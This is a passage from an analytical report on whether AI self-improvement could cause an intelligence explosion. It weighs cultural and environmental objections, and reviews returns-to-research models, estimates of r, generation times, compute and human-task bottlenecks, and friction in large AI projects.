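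The economist Robin Hanson gives most of the credit to culture. People can pass on what they learn, so a modern engineer starts from thousands of years of other people's work. In his view, if progress comes from many minds building on each other's discoveries, AI progress should also be spread over many systems and firms, and no single AI should get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky, who began a long debate with Hanson about this in late 2008, summarizes the position as saying that one AI would contribute only a tiny part of the progress made by a world economy of billions, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed this summary. Hanson still expects dramatic change. In 1998 he predicted that an economy with AI would double in size somewhere between once a month and once a year.

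On the cultural account, the human lead may be a one-time gain. Our ancestors crossed a threshold when they began to share knowledge through language, and an AI that already shares knowledge cannot cross it again. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only slightly past the threshold, because people cannot copy skills directly from one another, while AI systems could become "thousands of mutually telepathic Einsteins". He considers the reply that going from no sharing to a little may matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing, but points out that the printing press had enormous effects long after people had speech and writing.

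The evolutionary record cannot settle whether human ability comes mainly from better brains or from accumulated culture, because brains, language and populations all grew during the same period. But the cultural explanation is less reassuring than it was in 2008, because developers now train language models on a large part of everything people have written. Each model therefore starts with more accumulated culture than any person could absorb in a lifetime. If culture is the main source of human ability, AI may not need a much better "brain" than ours to surpass us. However, AI can get this advantage from the existing written record only once, and further gains have to come from somewhere else.

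### Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, took the cultural argument further in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello quotes much of it in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argues that intelligence is always fitted to a body, an environment and a set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up without human company never fully develop human abilities. Most of our intelligence, he writes, lies outside our heads, in books, tools and other people. Exceptionally intelligent people do not have exceptional power over the world, and he takes this as a sign that our circumstances limit us more than our brains do. He accepts that civilisation may create superhuman AI over centuries. But no single human has ever designed an intelligence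 greater than their own, and he expects no single AI will either.

Chollet also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when the results are averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with the example of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, an old rule due to Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

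(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about 67%. It soon works well for any biased coin, whereas a program that always predicts 73% works well only for a coin with that bias. A person is more general still, and would notice if a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails. All of these methods would be useless in a world without patterns, but the real world is full of patterns, so the theorem does not prevent one mind from being more general than another.

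Yudkowsky responds to the point about exceptional people by arguing that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so the differences between them are weak evidence about a brain a hundred times larger. The most intelligent chimpanzee never built a rocket, and that was no evidence about what humans could do. As for circumstances, he imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but whose computers are no faster. Progress might then be only fifty times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for experiments, but it would almost certainly not stay at its current pace.

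Chollet's claim that civilisation improves itself at a roughly linear rate is harder to assess. Crivello and Yudkowsky both object that the world economy has grown exponentially. Yet Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, which he blames on bureaucracy. Thorstad's observation that ideas get harder to find would also explain that steady pace, and it would apply to AI researchers too. Chollet is right that a mind needs tools, data and experience, but this doesn't show that it needs thirty years of experience, and AI systems already use the same libraries and software as people. His argument is therefore better evidence that improvement will take time than that it will stop near human level.

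### Tasks on which nobody can do much better

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the important comparison is between AI and people who use AI, and they expect AI to far outperform such people in relatively few real-world tasks. Chess is one of them because speed matters so much in it. In many other tasks, chance leaves an "irreducible error" that no amount of intelligence can remove, as in predicting the toss of a fair coin. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to this limit in some important fields. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

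Recent results seriously challenge the forecasting prediction. Wilson reports that the best AI team on Metaculus scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, when the difference was no longer statistically significant. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores dated from a single round in 2024. That is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, but it does not apply to Metaculus, where the professionals and the programs competed at the same time. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans, but he explains in *Tetlock Among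 the Machines* (2026) why he changed his mind. He has been working with a company that makes AI forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor should expect AI to tie with human forecasters if the humans are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, but a tie would also occur at the moment when AI was overtaking people. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander 2026), the founder of one AI forecasting company says that its system turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. If results like that hold up, the market's prices were well short of the limit, but successful gamblers are more likely to tell their stories than unsuccessful ones.

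Mistakes that always go the same way are better evidence of room for improvement. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One such surprise could be bad luck, but a run of errors in the same direction is reducible, because a better forecaster would correct for it.

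### Getting past human examples

Language models first learn to predict text that people have written. A model that only imitated its sources might have more knowledge than any one person, since it can draw on all of them, but there would be little reason to expect its best ideas to be better than theirs. If AI had no other way to learn, its progress might naturally stop at the human level.

Developers can also train a model on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests or formally proving a theorem. The model makes many attempts, the checker marks each one, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. A model that at first succeeds once in a hundred attempts may later succeed once in ten. It then begins to solve occasional problems that were previously out of reach, and developers can train it on those. Nobody has to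 know the solution in advance, but the method needs a reliable checker and at least a few successes to learn from. It is therefore harder to apply to diplomacy, where a result may take years and its causes may remain in dispute.

Go was an early demonstration that AI can far exceed human skill. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo on records of human games, then had it play against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and, five months later, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started without any human games. In three days of playing against itself, it went from random moves to a level far above any human, as Yudkowsky stressed in his reply to Chollet. Centuries of human play had not reached the limit of possible skill. However, Go is an unusually favourable case because the rules are exact, practice games are easy to generate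 and there is always a clear winner.

Mathematics is closer to ordinary intellectual work, and computers can check formal proofs. AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, with no human proof to imitate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also mentions formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Results like these show that AI can do more than recombine answers people have already found.

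They are weaker evidence for minds of a higher quality than ours. People still supplied the initial strategies, and AI's speed and very large number of attempts might explain much of what it has achieved in mathematics so far.

The same models still make mistakes that most people would not. Kelly and colleagues collected 136 groups of four similar questions. They kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question, and they chose questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, compared with 90.8% for individual people on the original questions. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Nobody gave people the same test. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone who was right 90.8% of the time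 would get four questions in a row right only about 68% of the time, so people are unreliable too.

The models and people made different kinds of mistakes. Visual errors, such as miscounting overlapping objects, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. People did best on visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of responding to the question as written. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that intelligence does not fit on a single scale. AI can be far better than people at one skill and worse at another, and there may be no single moment when it passes the human level in everything.

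More reasoning does not remove all of these weaknesses. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, the model's consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A faster version of the same model could reason more in the same time, but it would still miscount the keys on a crowded ring.

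## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

An early mathematical argument for an intelligence explosion relies on computer speed alone. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published it in 1985, and Yudkowsky repeated it in a 1996 essay. For decades, computer speed doubled about every two years. If AIs took over chip design, each doubling would halve the wait for the next, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, as in the mathematical singularity that Chalmers described.

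In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) recounts how the roboticist Hans Moravec improved the argument by showing that the machines do not have to double in speed each time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the waits are 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the waits shrink too slowly (2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months), and their sum grows without limit.

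Solomonoff's version assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but Thorstad's figures on chip research suggest otherwise. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, researchers who think twice as fast will need as long as they did for the previous doubling, and progress will not speed up.

### More researchers against harder problems

Recent versions of the argument are mostly about software, because a better program can start on the next improvement without waiting for new hardware to be built. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double algorithmic efficiency, so the same computers can then run two such AIs. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

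| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4.5, … | 2, 1.5, 1.1, … | progress speeds up, and all the doublings fit into 8 months |
| 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 2, 2, … | steady exponential growth |
| 2, 6, 18, … | 2, 3, 4.5, … | progress fades |

Improvements get harder to find in every row, including the one that ends in a mathematical singularity, so evidence that research is getting harder is not enough to rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on whether research gets harder faster than the workforce grows.

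Economists express the same balance with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ reflects duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but at λ = 0.6 they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β reflects ideas getting harder to find. At β = 0.4, once A has doubled, the same team improves it at about three-quarters of its former percentage rate.

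Now suppose that AI does all the research and the amount of computing stays fixed. Twice the efficiency means twice as many copies on the same machines, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

Each gain makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β, and more slowly if β is larger. The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β, so the dividing line is r = 1. The ratio is useful because researchers can estimate it before AI takes over the work. While A grows at a steady rate, L^λ must be rising as fast as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times whenever L doubles. For example, if a field's research effort has doubled and its efficiency has quadrupled, r is 2.

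Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β in the equation for the absolute increase in A. This report calls that exponent q. It is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1, but the two numbers usually differ. For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, q is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.5.

### Two worked cases

With those values, the growth rate rises as A^0.2, so each tenfold gain in efficiency makes progress about 1.6 times faster. If g is the growth rate at the start, A reaches infinity after 1/(0.2g) years. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general formula for such times, which applies whenever q is above 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, which makes g about 1.39 a year and puts the mathematical singularity 3.6 years away. The first tenfold gain takes 16 months, the second 10, the third a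 little over 6 and the fourth 4.

If β rises to 0.9 and everything else stays the same, the growth rate falls as A^(−0.3), halving with each tenfold gain. The first tenfold gain takes 2.4 years, the second 4.8, the third 9.5 and the fourth 19. A ten-thousandfold improvement therefore takes about 36 years, compared with three in the first case.

Even when progress fades, it can be fast for a while. Progress could jump when AI takes over the research, because there would suddenly be far more researchers. In an example from Forethought's report, efficiency doubles in the first month and r is 0.7. Later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but AI still becomes about thirty times as efficient within a year. Eth and Davidson compare this very roughly with the best AI systems' yearly gains from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. With r at 3, the doublings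 after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Ord points out that an explosion in this model is a "labour explosion". The variable A measures how many researchers the computers can run, and the equations don't make any of them more intelligent. The result would be a company of millions of Avas, which might count as a collective superintelligence but not as a mind of higher quality than ours. Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound, because the AIs could also spend some of their time making themselves smarter.

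### Bostrom's formula in the same terms

Bostrom's formula has the same structure. In it, intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power corresponds to L^λ, and recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of A, corresponds to A^(β−1). His case of constant recalcitrance is therefore β = 1. He lets the AI's effort rise in proportion to its intelligence, so λ is also 1, r is exactly 1, and growth is exponential. In his faster case, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. This is β = 0, where each further 10% improvement is no harder than the last.

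The chip figures in Thorstad's reply to Bostrom are strong evidence that β is above 0 for chips, which counts against Bostrom's 18-month curve. But an explosion needs only a β smaller than λ, and the chip figures alone do not show that β exceeds λ in AI software. An advantage of Jones's model over Bostrom's formula is that people can try to measure the model's exponents.

### What researchers know about r

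Most estimates of r come from comparing how fast a field's algorithms improved with how fast its research effort grew. The research group Epoch AI did this for computer vision. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

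From this and other evidence, Eth and Davidson guessed that r for AI software was between about 1 and 4. They lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the amount of hardware stays fixed. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, of which only the last is entirely above 1.

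These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they don't account for flaws in the data. Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort. For example, some progress in language models came from ideas in computer vision, but a count of language researchers leaves out the people who had those ideas. The estimate of r is too low if the number of omitted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, and too high if it grew faster. The estimates also use the efficiency of training an AI, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the efficiency of running it.

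A more serious problem is that computing grew enormously while researchers were making these improvements. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing and fairly small gains when trained with little. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may therefore have come from the growth in computing, in which case r would be lower once that growth stopped. Most estimates also err in the other direction, because they leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. They also treat greater ability as equivalent to more workers, although Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

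According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, and correcting this makes an intelligence explosion look more likely. A shortage of computing power for experiments could make one less likely, although two versions of one economic model gave divergent results in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

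Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to correct for several of these problems. They start from the figure for computer vision and adjust it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes each AI more capable | 2.8 |
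| Developers improve models after their initial training | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| There are no larger computers to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is only just above 1 and depends heavily on the adjustments. The second row doubles r because Davidson and Houlden judge that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as two doublings of the workforce. They base this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7 doublings, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without that adjustment, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and progress would fade. To reflect the uncertainty, they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress speeds up at first.

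These estimates of r make an explosion a serious possibility, since most of the central values are above 1 and were not chosen to produce that result. But none of them measures what will happen after AI takes over the research, and a plausible range for r includes values at which progress speeds up dramatically and values at which it soon slows down.

### How quickly a speed-up could come

Chan and colleagues calculate what would follow if the central estimates were right. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold speed-up takes about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, nine doublings take

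4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

After about a year and a half, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks. The calculation assumes full automation from the start and ignores limits on computing and data. Chan and colleagues also say that AI does not yet help with research enough for an explosion, citing a calibration by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues.

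The λ of 1.40 deserves more suspicion than it has received, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6. λ is meant to represent duplicated effort, which would make the pace less than double, and Jones's model normally keeps λ at 1 or below. If we keep r at about 1.39 but use the λ of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden prefer, the difference between λ and β shrinks to 0.17. A tenfold speed-up then takes about three years instead of one and a half, and it comes only after a millionfold gain in efficiency instead of less than four hundredfold. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly also depends on λ, and Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence about λ.

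A millionfold gain might also be more than software can provide. Davidson and Houlden therefore include a ceiling in their model, with r falling steadily to zero as software approaches it. They start from an AI system that could replace every researcher at a company with thirty equally capable copies, each thinking thirty times as fast. In their economic model, this 900-fold increase in labour makes progress only about 15 times as fast, with the extra copies contributing a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking a factor of 5.5. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8, partly because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

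The ceiling is the most speculative part. They suppose that training the first such system takes 10²⁸ computing operations, while a human brain uses about 10²⁴ in thirty years of learning, so matching the brain would be a ten-thousandfold gain in efficiency. They expect AI could go well beyond that, because people learn under severe restrictions. A brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in those thirty years, which is very little by the standards of machine learning. Allowing for error, they put the ceiling at 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times the starting efficiency.

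They then ran the model many times with different values:

| Progress at the recent overall pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| at least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to ChatGPT. The forecasters estimate that half of that progress came from more computing power, so without it, software would have to contribute twice as much. Thirty years of progress in one year would probably require a completely new way of building AI. These forecasts are more cautious than Bostrom's book, which described a transition over days or weeks as plausible. They are bolder than the view of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubted that a software explosion would last for more than one tenfold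 gain.

Most of the speed-up in a typical run comes from the initial jump. With the median values, progress becomes eight times as fast on the day the AI researchers start work. The feedback then raises the pace by only about another sixth before r drops below 1 and progress begins to slow. The forecast therefore depends less on r than one might expect, and more on how much a huge workforce can achieve with a fixed number of computers. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

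### The time each generation takes

In all of these models, improvement is continuous, as if AI became slightly better at research every second. In practice, developers have to finish an improved system before it can help with the next one. Ord shows that this greatly changes what is possible.

If an AI's score squares with every generation and each generation takes six months, a score of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and reaches 10¹⁶ after two years. This growth eventually overtakes any exponential curve, but it cannot produce a mathematical singularity, in which the score becomes infinite in a finite time. As long as the generation time stays above some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, however large.

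In the opposite case, each generation adds just one point, but the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on. Infinitely many generations fit into two years, so the score goes to infinity. Ord proves that a mathematical singularity requires both that the generation times shrink so fast that their sum is finite and that the gains add up to more than any limit. Moravec's contrast between n² and n, at the start of this section, illustrates the first requirement.

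In a continuous model, A can also grow faster than any exponential without reaching a mathematical singularity, if it increases at a rate proportional to A × log A. This might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. It is a narrow special case in continuous models, but very fast growth that stays finite is the normal result when generations take time.

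Generation times differ greatly between kinds of improvement. In Ord's examples, a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, a better method of initial training takes months, and changes to the software around a model take seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, but developers could shorten them by giving up some capability. For example, if training becomes thirty times as efficient, a company could finish its next run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model better. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and their probabilities changed by only a percentage point or two. However, that version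 assumes training can become as short as it needs to be, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

If generation times have a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach the minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. If every generation is 50% better than the last, AI becomes 2.25 times as good each year with two generations a year, and about 130 times as good with one generation a month. The second rate could take AI from human level to superintelligence very quickly, even though the growth rate has stopped rising. Ord makes a similar point about a simple tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade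 of ordinary progress every year.

People living through AI's self-improvement would find it hard to tell which path it was on. A measure of capability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue that pattern forever without reaching a mathematical singularity, though many people would take it as a sign of one. Values of r above 1 over a few years are some evidence of an explosion, but r can change later. Ord therefore suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

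Whether progress seems to speed up also depends on how it is measured. If an AI system stops making mistakes, the average time it works before making one becomes infinite, even though its accuracy has only risen to 100%. Ord thinks a popular measure from the evaluation group METR, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, behaves in much the same way. An AI with an infinite score would do routine computer work of any length without mistakes, but it might still be worse than a person at learning something new from a few examples.

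## What could slow or stop the process

Most of the calculations so far assume that AI can do all the research, and estimate how fast progress would then be. But human and AI researchers also need computers for experiments, data to learn from and time to train each new model, and people may decide to stop them. Any of these limits could keep AI close to the human level even if returns to research are above 1.

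### Computing for experiments

Suppose a company replaces its staff with a hundred times as many Avas but buys no new computers. The Avas have far more ideas than the old staff, but testing an idea about how to train AI usually means training a model. How much the company gains depends on whether researchers and computing are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if the Avas can make up for scarce computing by replacing large experiments with well-designed small ones. But if every good idea eventually needs a large test, they are complements, and adding Avas without computers is like hiring more taxi drivers for a shift when every taxi already has one.

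Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. With their usual formula and equal weight on both inputs, a larger workforce on the same computers has these effects:

| σ | Research output with 100 times the workforce | With 10,000 times the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | just under 2 times |
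| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

At σ = 0.5, output can never more than double, however many Avas the company runs.

Whitfill and Wu derive how high r must be for a software explosion at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, and in that case human researchers could set one off without AI.

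The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. When staff become more expensive relative to computing, a company that can easily replace one with the other buys much more computing per employee. In the baseline version of the model, σ is 2.58, which makes staff and computing strong substitutes. In a second version, which assumes researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make staff and experiments perfect complements.

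The two versions disagree because one uses the price of computing and the other uses the price of a near-full-size experiment. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that they were substituting computing for staff. But their largest models grew so quickly that the price of one near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not replace experiments with more staff.

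Neither estimate is secure. Both use only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, which was OpenAI's reported ratio in 2024. The second version therefore assumes that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make its result badly wrong. However, if the baseline version were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed its answer, but doing so changed the answer completely.

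More efficient algorithms would not necessarily relieve a shortage of experiments. They reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also let the company train a more ambitious model with the same computers, and that model requires larger experiments. Learning more from small experiments would help more. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. Researchers already learn from small tests to some extent, so the existing estimates partly reflect this benefit. The shortage would ease only if AI kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan and colleagues consider that plausible, but warn that small tests may become less informative about what works as the largest models grow.

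### Work that AI cannot do

Even with unlimited computing, a few tasks that only people can do could hold up everything else. If people have to do a share h of the work at their usual speed and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, AI that is ten times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of 5.3. AI that is a hundred times as fast raises this to 9.2, and even infinitely fast AI cannot exceed the tenfold limit in Thorstad's example. A hundredfold speed-up would require people's share of the work to fall to 1% or less. As an example of work that still needs people, Chan and colleagues mention research debugging tasks that GPT-6 fails but experienced people can complete in hours or days.

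The faster the human share shrinks, the less the limit matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds a model around how fast it shrinks. In the model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets out of a given amount of computing on those tasks. Simpler models add the two together, and so share the doubtful assumption that enough mediocre researchers can replace a genius.

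In the model, improvements in efficiency and capability can't replace each other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly but then has to wait for people. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the company has to spread the same computing power over all of them, so the automated workforce doesn't grow.

The limit set by people's tasks can also be higher than the simple arithmetic suggests. With unlimited computing, research output in the model can reach h^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people could do alone, where σ now measures how well one research task can replace another. If no task can replace any other (σ = 0), a human share of a tenth gives the same tenfold limit as before. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold, because a company can partly make up for scarce human judgement by doing more of the other tasks.

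An intelligence explosion in this model requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency by dividing the logarithm of its recent growth (about 2.5-fold a year) by the logarithm of the growth in research staff at AI companies (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, just above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. In the model, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work, an estimate based on the lengths of METR's tasks. This gives returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

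Since all of these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of progress are fast enough for an explosion | 49% |
| Only efficiency is too slow | 37% |
| Only capability is too slow | 7% |
| Both are too slow | 7% |

Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

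The finding that efficiency is the likelier limit is more reliable than the 49% figure, but it still depends on METR's tasks being typical of AI research. If choosing what to work on is much harder to automate than a long programming task, the model overstates progress in capability. The model also leaves out computing for experiments, so if Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, an explosion is less likely than the draws suggest. However, the model may also understate the chance of an explosion, because it would count AI with better research judgement than any person only as more efficient, even if that AI found ideas people would never have had.

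### Data, feedback and training time

Language models have used up much of the text they depend on. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for AI that is already better than they are.

Programming and mathematics largely escape this shortage, because AI can learn from thousands of automatically checked attempts in a day. Biology is much slower. Testing whether a drug lengthens the life of mice requires keeping mice until they die, which can take two or three years. Running many experiments at once produces more results but doesn't shorten the wait. The results are also noisy, because a mouse may die early for reasons unrelated to the drug.

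AI research is closer to programming than to biology. An AI can change a training method, run it and measure the result inside a data centre. A shortage of data from the physical world might therefore do little to stop AI from improving AI, but it could still delay superintelligence, which needs much broader abilities. The first systems to emerge from an intelligence explosion might be extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics but still have to wait for the results of animal experiments. They might also need less data than their predecessors, since it is possible to learn from far less, as humans do.

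Training runs of three months or more set a minimum generation time unless developers can shorten them. One proposed solution is to keep improving the same basic model with further training, which takes much less time than starting again. More efficient training would also help, but the savings so far have sometimes been small. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, which saves less than a day on a three-month run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either solution can go.

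Even without a solution, as Ord's calculations show, long training runs would limit the pace of improvement without stopping it.

### Friction in large projects

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that many smaller losses will together seriously slow the process. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. Lambert has trained language models, and most of his reasons come from how that work is done.

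One reason the process could slow is that AI is best at improving a single number. AI agents can already run experiments that make a model better at predicting text, but a model that predicts text better isn't always more useful. The best researchers improve many qualities at once and make many separate ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. AutoML, a set of methods for designing models automatically, caused great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed how he worked.

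Lambert also doubts that huge numbers of AI agents can work usefully on one problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can keep thirty or forty busy, but few could think of three or four hundred worthwhile tasks a day. AI managers could come up with the tasks instead, but Lambert expects them to run into the same difficulty, and agents based on the same model tend to produce similar ideas. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. This estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems, and the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. If Lambert is right, nearly all of these researchers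 would be repeating one another's work.

He also mentions company politics, since people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing, but he considers this a minor obstacle.

Friction doesn't make progress linear unless it grows along with the gains. If AI would otherwise double in quality every year but friction wasted half of each gain, quality would still improve by 50% a year, which is exponential growth. Lambert argues that losses rise as companies add more agents, which fits the Metaculus result where a team of 274 forecasting programs did far worse than a team of ten. But he doesn't measure how fast the losses rise, so his essay supports a lower estimate of λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, better than it supports linear progress. He also thinks AI might replace most remote workers, so his forecast doesn't rule out something close to human-level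 AI.

### Deciding to slow down

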